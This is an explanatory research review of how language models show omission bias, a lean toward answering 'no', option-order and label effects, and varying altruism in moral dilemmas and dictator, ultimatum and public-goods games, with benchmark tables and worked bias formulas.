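| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | +17.4 |
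| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | +15.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | −16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | −2.7 |

The difference shows how much more often a model chooses an outcome when it requires no action than when it requires action. In the deer case, a model can choose euthanasia by answering "yes" in the first version or "no" in the second. Consistent pairs of answers add equally to both totals, so only contradictory pairs can make the totals differ. Converted to the same scale, 404 Media's figures are about +49 for the 2024 models and about 0 for people.

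The difference also helps distinguish a preference from random inconsistency. A model that decided every answer by coin toss would show 25% omission bias and 25% action bias, a difference of zero. GLM-4.6 has almost exactly 25% omission bias but rarely shows action bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is even more one-sided. It contradicted itself in 40 of the 218 scenarios, and it chose inaction both times in 39 of them.

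A low omission bias rate can mislead because a model can also contradict itself by favoring intervention. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the second-lowest rate in the group, at 6.3%, but it recommended intervening in both versions of 22.7% of the scenarios. In total, its answers were contradictory in 29% of scenarios, compared with 18% for Qwen3.5 27B, whose omission bias rate was more than twice as high. Lee and colleagues warn against treating a low omission bias rate as proof that a model is robust.

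GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 showed slightly more action bias than omission bias, but the gap was only about six scenarios for each, which chance could easily produce. The GPT-4o result is still surprising because GPT-4o was one of the four models behind Cheung and colleagues' findings. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, so the two teams may not have tested the same version. The questions also differed. For instance, OMIT's debt scenario states what will happen if you go ahead and if you don't, and stating the downside of inaction this plainly may weaken a preference for it. Whatever the reason, a model's omission bias on one set of questions doesn't reliably predict its omission bias on another.

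In all three families where Lee and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model, the larger one had less omission bias. The rate fell from 55.0% to 29.8% for Gemma, from 49.1% to 11.0% for Llama and from 27.4% to 16.5% for Qwen. The larger models were also more consistent, by 18 to 39 points, and none had a much higher action bias rate than its smaller relative, so they had not simply replaced omission bias with action bias. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fit the same pattern, although OpenAI has not published their sizes. Lee and colleagues do not claim a general law, because models in one family can also differ in their training data and fine-tuning.

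With 218 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma 3 12B runs from 48% to 62%. With 13 scenarios, the margin would be about 27 points in either direction. The larger sample doesn't fix another weakness. "No" means inaction in both versions, so a model that merely favours the word "no" would look just as biased as one that favours inaction.

OMIT had no human participants, so it cannot show whether any of these models is more biased than people. Its coverage of recent models is also limited. The thirteen include Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.3, which are fairly new, but not Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.5, which Huang tested for yes–no bias.

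### Why contested cases show more bias

The benchmark's rates are higher than they would be for ambiguous dilemmas in general. The eight main models had an average omission bias of about 30% in the 218 selected scenarios, compared with 17% in a random sample of the same size from all 657 and 12% in a sample of the rejected ones. For the five additional models, the averages were 16.6%, 7.5% and 5.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 17.9% in the selected scenarios and 8.3% in the random sample from all 657.

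Lee and colleagues regard this as evidence that their panel works. All thirteen models showed the most omission bias in the selected scenarios, and the main models' average rate rose with the number of different answer pairs the five theorists gave. The panel's selection raised the average by 9 to 12 points, much more than cruder methods did. Choosing the scenarios with the most kinds of harm or rule violation raised it by 2 to 5 points, and choosing the 218 longest scenarios made no reliable difference.

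A simplified example shows why contested cases might have this effect. Suppose a model scores both outcomes on their merits, then adds two points to the one that requires no action. If a quick death for the deer scores nine and leaving it alive scores three, the model chooses euthanasia in both versions. If the scores are six and five, it chooses inaction in both versions and answers "no" twice. The model's bias toward inaction is equally strong in both cases but affects its answers only in the second. Huang found a similar pattern with yes/no wording. Models gave matching verdicts to opposite questions when they clearly favored one outcome, but their verdicts diverged when they were nearly undecided.

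An omission bias rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. Gemma 3 12B's rate of 55% does not mean that it contradicts itself on more than half of the moral questions people ask it, since many of those have a fairly clear answer. A model with a low rate may still prefer inaction but hold firmer views about the outcomes. Firmer views could partly explain why the larger models did better.

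### Findings that point the other way

In some studies, models seem no more passive than people, or clearly less so. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. In six of them, respondents rated how moral it was to harm someone directly, to harm someone indirectly and to do nothing, on a scale from 1 ("not at all moral") to 7 ("very moral").

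In one of these scenarios, five patients with COVID-19 need a ventilator that a young man is already using. The hospital director can take him off it, divert some of his oxygen to the others, which will eventually kill him, or do nothing. About 75% of the human participants gave doing nothing the lowest possible rating. ChatGPT rated it 1 and Claude rated it 2, while they rated diverting the oxygen 4 and 5. In a car-crash scenario, 82% of people gave inaction the lowest rating, and the models again rated it 1 and 2. In a trolley problem with three options, doing nothing was the most popular choice among people, at 39%, but both models chose to divert the trolley.

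The models did not show a general preference for action. Claude rated doing nothing above both alternatives in two of the six scenarios. In one, a company can save its staff from rebels by sacrificing an employee, and in the other, torture could reveal where a criminal has hidden several children. Both models refused to push the man in the footbridge case, as did most people who answered in Persian or English. Both models also refused to move a dying son to a better hospital where he would fatally infect vulnerable nurses, although 47% of people would have moved him.

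Barabadi and colleagues' study is weak evidence about omission bias. They used the ordinary chat interface, and their results for the yes/no dilemmas rest on a single answer from each model. They did not reverse the default, so a low rating for doing nothing may only reflect its bad consequences, such as the five deaths in the ventilator case. A model could also give inaction a low rating and still recommend it when someone asks what to do. The answers also depended on the version of the model. ChatGPT 4 and 5 made the same choice 82% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so 71% of the time.

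Repeated testing shows a sharper contrast between a chat model and a reasoning model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests for advice on each of two dilemmas, put to GPT-4o and to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. GPT-4o recommended pulling the trolley lever in 41.5% of its answers and advised against it in 30.7%, and most of the rest gave no clear verdict. o1-mini recommended pulling the lever in 99.2%. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o1-mini recommended it in 40.1% of its answers, advised against it in 19.4% and declined to answer in 33.1%.

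Wu and Deng (2025) also reported a comparatively strong tendency to act in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. Perhaps writing out an argument before the verdict makes the consequences of doing nothing harder to overlook. Lee and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since asking models to think step by step lowered their average omission bias, though it raised their action bias.

The trolley results cannot show that o1-mini prefers action itself, because pulling the lever and pushing the man also save the most lives and correspond to the answer "yes". Testing for that preference would require cases in which acting makes things worse, like those in the CNI model.

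In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian and colleagues (2025) had six language models discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or groups of three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit others, all six rated the harm as more acceptable in a group than alone. Groups of people shift in the same direction. Accepting harm for the greater good differs from preferring action, but in these dilemmas the harm comes from acting. Cheung and Lee tested single chatbots, which may therefore give more passive advice than systems in which several models confer.

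## Yes–no bias, and how to tell it from omission bias

A model that answers "no" when asked whether to leave a call and help a roommate may be favouring inaction, or it may be favouring the word "no". Researchers can separate these explanations by reversing the question so that "no" means helping, while keeping the choice the same. Cheung and colleagues did this and found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" whether it meant acting or not acting.

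*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, a preprint, reports that GPT-4o was the only model that did not lean towards answering "no" in the second study's moral dilemmas. The abstract makes no such exception for omission bias, so GPT-4o apparently favoured inaction without favouring the word "no". If so, a model can have omission bias without yes–no bias.

GPT-4o seems to have done less well on everyday conflicts. For the Reddit cases, 404 Media reports a gap between "yes" and "no" answers of 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points across four models, including GPT-4o, compared with 4.6 points for people. At a gap of 33.7 points, a model answers "yes" about a third of the time instead of half, and reversing the question shifts its advice by the same amount.

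People had a gap of 4.6 points. Cheung told 404 Media that people do not show this bias, while Dolan writes that wording had some influence on their answers. Neither account gives a margin of error, so the human gap could be due to chance. Even the least affected model had a gap about twice as large.

### Agreement, flattery and misread negation

People who answer surveys tend to lean the other way, agreeing with statements partly because someone has put them forward. Psychologists call this acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect. A model that had picked up this habit from human writing would say "yes" whether it was asked about leaving the call or staying on it, so acquiescence cannot explain a lean to "no".

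The opposite tendency, to reject whatever the question proposes, is harder to rule out. In the roommate questions, a model that tends to reject proposals gives the same answers as one that tends to say the word "no". Their answers differ if the question is "Do you disagree that you should leave?", because "no" then accepts the proposal. They also differ if the models have to answer with a letter that stands for "yes" or "no".

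Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is another possible explanation, but the test questions mostly state no opinion for a model to agree with. Someone who asks "Should I leave the call?" may seem to want permission, but that would push a sycophantic model towards "yes".

People who ask the Reddit forum "Am I the asshole?" are hoping for a "no". 404 Media summarizes the third study's pairs in this form, with one question about doing something and one about not doing it. A model that answered "no" to both would reassure the user each time without contradicting itself, since neither choice has to be shameful. The roommate questions avoid this problem because they ask what to do. The exact wording of the prompts therefore determines how much of the gap of 9.8 to 33.7 points is a lean to "no" and how much is reassurance.

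A model could also give the same answer to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" because it misread the negation. In any single dilemma, this looks like yes–no bias. But the model would say "yes" twice about actions it approves of and "no" twice about actions it disapproves of, so these errors cancel out over a balanced set of dilemmas, while a bias toward "no" remains.

### Does the lean appear outside moral questions?

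Braun tested five models on yes/no questions about legal documents, such as whether a contract clause is valid or whether a sentence is a definition. The models were two versions of Llama 3, Mistral Small, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o. Each question came in several forms. A neutral form offered two verdicts, such as "valid" and "void". Some of the other forms asked whether the model agreed with the first verdict, and others asked whether it disagreed.

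In English, all five models answered "no" to the agreement question more often than they chose the second verdict in the neutral form. Four of them also gave more "no" answers to the disagreement question, where "no" means agreeing. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

Braun's own counts do not support this conclusion. Answering "no" to the disagreement question means choosing the first verdict, but he compares the number of "no" answers with the number of neutral answers that chose the second. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first verdict in 2,915 of 3,394 neutral answers, so it would have answered "no" 2,915 times if it had kept all its verdicts. It answered "no" only 1,390 times. Braun records this as a rise of 190% because his baseline is the 479 neutral answers that chose the second verdict.

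Comparing the two opposite questions removes the need for the baseline. If a model is consistent, its "no" answers to the two questions should add up to 3,394. The last two columns are this report's calculations from Braun's English counts.

| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Total | Share of 3,394 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 | 74% |
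| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 | 102% |

Four of the five models leaned toward "yes" by 20 to 30 points, and GPT-4o hardly leaned either way. Braun saw no clear pattern in German or Polish, but the same calculation shows all five models leaning toward "yes" on his Polish questions. On the German ones, some lean toward "yes" and others toward "no".

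Some of the bias towards "yes" may come from models misreading negation. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" 2,279 times to the agreement question and 2,004 times to the disagreement question, as if the two were nearly the same. Llama 3.3 70B clearly distinguished them, answering "yes" 1,289 and 3,125 times respectively. Braun used only one phrasing for each form, and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is awkward even for a person. Still, nothing in his data suggests that language models favour "no" on every subject.

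### Four versions of one dilemma

A test can measure the two biases separately by reversing both the question, which reveals a tendency to answer "no", and what happens by default, which reveals a preference for inaction. The formula below is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies.

Let w = +1 if "yes" means acting and −1 if "yes" means refraining. Let o = +1 if acting brings about outcome A and −1 if refraining does. The probability of a "yes" is then

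P(yes) = 0.5 + b0 + b1·w + b2·w·o

The coefficient b0 measures the lean toward "yes", so a negative value is a lean toward "no". b1 measures the lean toward action, so a negative value is a preference for inaction. b2 measures the preference for outcome A. The product w·o is +1 whenever "yes" leads to A, whether by acting or by refraining.

In the roommate story, let A be the outcome in which she gets help. You help her by leaving the call in the original version, and by staying put in the variant where you are sitting next to her. Suppose a model leans toward "no" (b0 = −0.15), prefers inaction (b1 = −0.20) and mildly prefers helping (b2 = 0.10).

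| Situation | Question | w | o | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | "Do you leave to help her?" | +1 | +1 | 0.25 |
| Next to her | "Do you get up and go to the meeting?" | +1 | −1 | 0.05 |
| On the call | "Do you stay on the call?" | −1 | +1 | 0.45 |
| Next to her | "Do you stay and help her?" | −1 | −1 | 0.65 |

A researcher would see only the last column and could work backwards from it:

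- The average of all four is 0.35, which is 0.15 below 0.5, so b0 = −0.15.
- "Yes" means acting in the first two rows, which average 0.15, and refraining in the last two, which average 0.55. Half the difference gives b1 = −0.20.
- "Yes" gets the roommate help in the first and last rows, which average 0.45. The middle two average 0.25. Half the difference gives b2 = 0.10.

The formula has only three unknowns, so the four percentages also allow one check. The formula assumes that the lean to "no" is equally strong in both situations, so the two "yes" probabilities should have the same total on the call as next to the roommate. Both totals are 0.70 (0.25 + 0.45 on the call and 0.05 + 0.65 next to the roommate). If they differed, the two situations would differ in some way that the formula leaves out.

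The two questions about the call would be enough to measure the lean to "no", but not the preference for inaction. The lean shows up in the total, which falls short of 1 by 0.30, twice the size of b0.

### What OMIT measures

OMIT, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses only questions like those in the first two rows, where "no" means inaction. A model that always answered "no" would therefore get an omission bias rate of 100%.

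OMIT measures the sum of b0 and b1. The omission bias rate minus the action bias rate equals 1 minus the sum of the two probabilities of "yes", or −2(b0 + b1). For the model in the example, that is 1 − 0.25 − 0.05, or 70 points. A second model with no preference for inaction (b1 = 0) but a much stronger lean to "no" (b0 = −0.35) would have the same probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05, so its OMIT results would be the same. The reversed questions would distinguish the two models, because the second would answer "yes" to them only 5% and 25% of the time, while the first does so 45% and 65% of the time.

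Gemma 3 12B had the largest difference on OMIT, 54 points, so its b0 and b1 add up to about −0.27. A preference for inaction could account for all of that sum or none of it. A small difference is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4o's was close to zero, so it could have had neither bias, or a lean to "yes" could have offset a preference for inaction.

Every scenario prompt ends with "Answer yes or no". Because "no" always comes last, a model that prefers the last option listed would also seem to prefer inaction.

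Lee and colleagues could fix most of this by adding two questions to each scenario, worded so that "yes" means inaction. In the story of the injured deer, they could ask "Will you leave the deer as it is?" when the friend is waiting, and "Will you let your friend go ahead?" when the friend is about to act. Until someone runs that test, OMIT's rates are best read as an upper limit on omission bias for any model that leans towards "no".

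### The word and its place on the page

Even b0 can have more than one source. Huang separated the sources by asking ten models whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, changing only that one word. Both questions concern the same action, so a preference for inaction cannot produce a gap between them. Half the prompts listed "yes" first, and the rest listed "no" first.

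Huang's scale runs from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to +1, for one that always answers "yes". With reasoning switched off and "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, so it said "yes" to only about one question in twenty. By comparing the two orders, Huang attributes −0.70 of this score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position. Listing "no" first doesn't change a preference for the word, but it makes a preference for the last option favour "yes". The two effects then partly cancel, and the score is about −0.49.

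For Claude Haiku 4.5, the position of the answer mattered almost as much as the word. Of its −0.74 score, −0.40 came from the word "no" and −0.33 from "no" being listed last, so listing "no" first would bring the lean close to zero. Both Gemini models instead leaned towards the first option in these yes/no questions.

Some of the newer models lean slightly to "yes". Claude Sonnet 5 scored +0.07 with reasoning off and +0.12 with low reasoning, and GPT-5.4 mini scored +0.19 with low reasoning. Claude Opus 5 still leaned to "no" without reasoning, but at its maximum setting every part of the bias was small. A general lean to "no" therefore fairly describes most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested in 2024, but not the models of 2026.

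Indecision could explain some of these results, since a model that neither approves nor opposes might say "no" twice, but Huang's data suggest that it is not the main cause. When the models described their decision in their own words, 97.5% of the answers committed to one side. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were also close to undecided on nearly all of the dilemmas, yet without reasoning Sonnet 4.5 had a word score of −0.70 and GPT-5.4 mini had one of −0.03. If indecision produced the double "no", both models should have shown it.

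Huang also told the models to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse, and varied the order. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, then gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, whichever letter stood for it, although it had shown almost no lean (−0.08) in the ordinary yes/no format. One possible explanation is that the model tends to affirm but also avoids the word "yes", and the two tendencies cancel out when "yes" is the only way to affirm.

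This preference depends on how the researcher reverses the question. In a follow-up, Huang used Cheung and colleagues' method of replacing the whole question with its opposite, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 on the same scale to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The preference may be more a response to the verbs "approve" and "oppose" than a tendency to affirm in general.

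A lean toward "no" measured with one kind of question also doesn't carry over to another. Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 corresponds to a difference of about 91 points between omission and action bias in OMIT. The actual difference was 17, so the same lean could have been at work there only if a strong preference for action had offset most of it. Differences between the studies may explain the gap: OMIT's questions use "Will you?" and Huang's use "Do you approve?", their stories differ, and Huang could not decode all of this model's answers. Whatever the reason, subtracting a lean toward "no" measured elsewhere would not correct OMIT's results.

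### Why a small gap can mislead

The formula with b0, b1 and b2 adds the biases to a preference as if they always had the same effect. That cannot hold when a model is nearly certain, because a probability cannot go above 1 or below 0. Huang uses a curve instead:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability of choosing the option with the best overall consequences. θ is the model's underlying view of the dilemma, on a scale from −1 to +1. Huang measured it separately with rating scales. The wording shifts that view by m in one direction or the other. The number s describes how gradually the answer changes from one side to the other, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

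With invented values of 0.2 for both m and s, an undecided model (θ = 0) chooses the option 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other, a gap of 46 points. A model that strongly favours the option (θ = 0.8) chooses it 99% and 95% of the time.

A small gap can therefore mean either that the wording has little effect on a model's answers or that the model was close to undecided on few of the dilemmas tested. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning is an example of the first, because the wording barely changed its answers even though it was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and Huang's curve suggests that its small overall score combines two larger biases in opposite directions.

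### Order effects in other choices

Position also matters when the options are not words like "yes" and "no". Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, asked three models to choose between job applicants and nine models to choose a wall colour for a child's room. They grouped the options into four levels of quality and presented every pair in both orders.

The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured the first colour in the two best groups and the second in the two worst. In most of the moral dilemmas here, both options are unpleasant. If the same pattern applied to them, it would favour the last answer, which in "yes or no" is "no". Huang's Claude results would fit that explanation, but the Gemini results would not.

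Yin and colleagues also tested whether the order of the options only breaks ties or overrides a real preference. These cases look the same at temperature 0, because the model picks whichever option comes first (or last) every time. At temperature 1, the answers vary, and the researchers can count them over both orders. If each option wins half the time, the model is indifferent and order breaks the tie. If one wins more often, the model has a preference that order reversed, which Yin and colleagues call a fragile preference. They found that some models recommended the option they ranked lower because of such reversals.

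The four-version test has the same problem. The model in the roommate example has probabilities of 0.25, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.65, so at temperature 0 it would answer "no", "no", "no" and "yes" every time. Working backwards from 0, 0, 0 and 1 gives −0.25 for b0, −0.25 for b1 and 0.25 for b2. All three are wrong, and the preference for helping is two and a half times too large. The check on the totals would catch the error, since the two "yes" probabilities add up to 0 on the call and 1 next to the roommate. To measure the size of each bias, researchers need repeated answers at a higher temperature.

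### When a label looks like a moral preference

A preference for a label can even look like a set of moral values. Oh and Demberg repeated an earlier experiment in which language models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They tested the small chat version of Llama 2 on 50,000 prompts, each describing two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2". As in the original experiment, the model seemed to favour larger groups, older people and people of higher status, and to favour passengers over pedestrians. It also seemed to favour swerving over driving straight on, which would be a preference for action.

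Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without altering the stories. The model chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a usable answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. When they swapped the original labels, so that the first story became "Case 2", the model strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever it contained.

The program that generated the prompts had not spread the characteristics evenly across the two labels, so a fixed habit of choosing one label could look like a moral preference. Suppose that older people survive in 60% of the "(B)" outcomes (an invented figure). A model that always answers "(B)" will then spare older people 60% of the time and seem to value them more. Once Oh and Demberg balanced the prompts, some models showed no clear preference on several of the characteristics and chose more or less at random.

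In many of the unusable answers, the model said it could not choose because people would die either way. Oh and Demberg consider that a good response in principle, but they exclude it from the analysis. A model's apparent values can therefore be based on the cases in which it did not object to the question.

### Trolley questions in different words

Refusals can distort yes/no questions in the same way. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, returned to the finding that GPT-4o recommends pulling the trolley lever far less often than the reasoning model o1-mini. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with two other reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a "Yes or No". He tried three variations, each with 100 requests per model:

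- reversing the order to "No or Yes"
- describing the situation in full instead of naming it
- asking whether pulling the lever is morally permissible instead of whether the user should do it

Reversing the order made no difference to GPT-4o, which said "yes" 14% of the time in both cases. Describing the situation raised this to 100%, and asking about permissibility raised it to 99%. On the original prompt, GPT-4o said "no" only 17% of the time and refused or gave no clear verdict the other 69%, so its low "yes" rate did not mean that it opposed pulling the lever. On the two reworded versions, all four models said "yes" at least 94% of the time, so the contrast between chat and reasoning models disappeared.

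The question about permissibility is not equivalent to the other prompts, although Himmelreich treats it as if it were. Many people think a bystander may divert the trolley but does not have to, so they could consistently answer "yes" to "Is it permissible?" and "no" to "Should I?". The full description avoids this objection because it leaves the question unchanged, and it had the same effect on GPT-4o.

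The distinction probably matters more for the footbridge case. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" 92% of the time when asked whether pushing the man is permissible, and no more than 7% of the time in the other three versions. The reasoning models o3-mini and o3 mostly refused to answer the original prompt, but when the prompt described the situation, o3-mini recommended pushing him in 71% of its answers and o3 in 43%, while GPT-4o never did.

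Reversing the order changed how often the models refused. With "No or Yes", o3 refused 28% of the time instead of 55%, and its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. Its "yes" answers stayed at 5% or 6%, so a researcher who counted only those would have missed the change. The four-version formula has the same problem, because it allows for only "yes" and "no" answers.

A model's bias toward "yes" or "no" can also depend heavily on the dilemma. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to every version of the trolley question at least 88% of the time, even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers there depended more on the word than on its meaning. In the footbridge case, it almost always answered "no" in three of the four versions.

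The same question can also get different answers on different days. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% on March 14, although OpenAI reported the same model version on both dates. Himmelreich suspects a change in the safety filters around the model but could not confirm it. The 16-point drop is larger than the smallest yes–no gap in the Reddit cases. Researchers who test a model on one version of a dilemma one week and the reversed version the next could therefore mistake an unannounced update for a bias.

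## Altruism in language models' advice and in economic games

In Cheung and colleagues' collective action problems, such as saving water in a drought, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. Other researchers have tested models for altruism by having them divide money in simple games, and their results vary much more. Some models offer the other player more than half of the money, and others offer almost nothing.

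### Four meanings of altruism

Researchers use the word "altruism" for at least four kinds of answer:

- advising someone else to give, for example when a user asks whether to donate a bonus
- choosing to give in a hypothetical case, such as a friend who is ill and needs money
- giving in a game with stated payoffs, such as dividing $10 with a stranger
- describing oneself as altruistic, for example by agreeing with "I like helping people I don't know"

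The model gives up nothing in any of these cases. When it gives advice, any sacrifice is the user's, and in the other three cases nobody loses anything, because the friend and the money exist only in the prompt. People in economic experiments usually take home what they keep, so someone who gives away $5 of $10 leaves with $5 less. A model's generosity therefore isn't evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices, though it can still have practical consequences, since a company could let the model negotiate with real money.

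The amount a chatbot would give in a hypothetical scenario can also depend on the earlier conversation. In *Risk and prosocial behavioural cues elicit human-like response patterns from AI chatbots*, researchers talked to chatbots about films that make people anxious or happy, then asked how much they would donate to a sick friend. ChatGPT-4 gave less after the conversation about anxiety than with no earlier conversation, while the conversation about happy films made no significant difference. Neither conversation significantly changed ChatGPT-3.5's answers.

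### Altruism that requires no action

Cheung and colleagues' collective action problems included Dolan's example of whether to help a competitor. The table groups 404 Media's figures by whether the altruistic option required action, and adds an average.

| Altruistic option | People | Models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| requires action | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 |
| requires no action | about 50% | 99.25% | about 49 |
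| average, if both kinds are equally common | about 50% | about 75% | about 25 |

The models appeared more altruistic than people only on the questions where altruism required no action. On those questions, they appeared almost perfectly altruistic.

Omission bias probably explains part of the 99.25%, but it can't explain the whole pattern. A model with human-like altruism and a strong preference for inaction would rarely help when helping required action. These models helped about half the time in that case, so a preference for helping must have roughly offset their preference for inaction. When helping required no action, both preferences favored helping, and together they produced the 99.25%. If their effects add up, each accounts for about half of the 49-point difference.

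The average of 75% is a better measure of altruism, because a preference for inaction raises the score on problems where altruism requires no action and lowers it on problems where altruism requires action. This holds only if the two kinds of problem are equally common, and 404 Media doesn't report how many there were of each. The same models would average 83% if altruism required no action in six of the nine problems, and 66% if it required no action in three.

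These percentages come from a news report. The abstract of Cheung and colleagues' paper confirms that the models were more altruistic than the participants, but doesn't give the size of the difference. A tendency to answer "no" could also have contributed, if "no" usually meant inaction in these questions.

When the model was asked to emulate a person, an answer more altruistic than people's own answers was an inaccurate imitation. Such an answer may be better evidence of how the model expects people to respond than of what it would recommend.

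### The rules of the games

Economists study generosity with games that remove most of the context. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. The giver gets nothing in return, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing.

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) makes an offer that the other (the responder) can reject, leaving both with nothing. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite earlier findings that proposers offer about 40% on average and that responders often reject offers below 20%. By contrast, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

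A large offer in the ultimatum game may reflect generosity or fear of rejection. Recipients in the dictator game can't reject offers, so comparing the two games shows roughly how much of an ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection. People typically offer more in the ultimatum game.

The public goods game is closest to Cheung and colleagues' drought. In the version that Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave to language models, four players each receive the same sum and either contribute it to a group project or keep it. The contributions are doubled and divided equally among all four players, including those who contributed nothing. With $10 each, one player's earnings are:

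| The other three | You contribute | You keep your $10 |
|---|---|---|
| all contribute | $20 | $25 |
| all keep their money | $5 | $10 |

Keeping the money earns you $5 more, whatever the others do. But if everyone keeps it, each player ends up with $10 instead of the $20 they would get if everyone contributed. Contributing is altruistic because it costs you $5 and gives each of the other three players $5. A free-rider is someone who keeps the money and still takes a share of the project. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game with the same conflict between individual and group gain.

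### Predicting how much people give

In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) tested how well four chatbots could predict people's generosity in dictator games. They collected the instructions and participants' choices from 106 experiments in 12 countries, and compared the chatbots' predictions with those choices.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly identified three main types of people: those who act in their own interest, those who dislike unequal outcomes and those who are fully altruistic. But both models consistently underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism, which Capraro and colleagues call an "optimistic bias". Bard and Bing did not reproduce the general pattern.

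This is a factual error, whereas a recommendation to give may be good advice even if few people would follow it. The error could explain some of the excess altruism GPT-4o showed when it had to imitate a person in Cheung and colleagues' study, but it would explain the advice less well.

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma gave models different personas in dictator games and compared their behaviour with people's. The models differed substantially from people and from one another, and giving them a human-like identity was not enough to make them behave like humans.

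### Ten models divide a sum of rupees

Polachek and colleagues repeated a 2011 experiment from villages in Northeast India, with language models as the proposers. In the original, 458 people offered a share of a sum ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game. They also told each model that it already had either no money or 493 rupees, and tested each combination 150 times per model.

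The instructions explained that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that a proposer who wants money should therefore offer the minimum. The original researchers chose this wording to obtain low offers. It apparently worked, since people offered 19% on average, less than half of what they offer in most ultimatum games.

The table gives each model's average ultimatum offer for stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, and the game in which it gave more.

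| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Gave more in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | ultimatum game |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | ultimatum game |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | dictator game |
| GPT-4o | 34% | dictator game |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | ultimatum game, except at 200,000 rupees |
| GPT-4 | 23% | dictator game |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | ultimatum game |
| People (2011) | 19% | – |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | dictator game |
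| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | ultimatum game |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | dictator game |

Five models clearly offered more than the villagers, but only GPT-5.1 offered more than the 40% usual in other experiments. The other four may have been less generous than people normally are, but less influenced than the villagers by the argument for offering the minimum.

GPT-5.1 made the largest ultimatum offers but gave less in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, so caution may account for some of its generosity. DeepSeek-R1 was more extreme, giving almost nothing in the dictator game and most often offering a single rupee in the ultimatum game. In the reasoning it writes before answering, it openly considers how little it can offer. In one example with 20 rupees, it starts with an offer of one rupee, notes that people in experiments reject offers they find unfair, and moves on to amounts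 between four and eight.

The five models that gave more in the dictator game are harder to explain. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish a game where the offer can be rejected from one where it can't. The instructions may have contributed, since those for the ultimatum game contain a longer argument for the minimum offer. But *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* reports the same reversal in advice from an older model, GPT-3.5, which across nearly 60,000 answers advised giving 56% more on average in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. When Polachek and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo the proposer, it gave more in the ultimatum game at most stakes, so a model's advice doesn't reliably predict how it plays.

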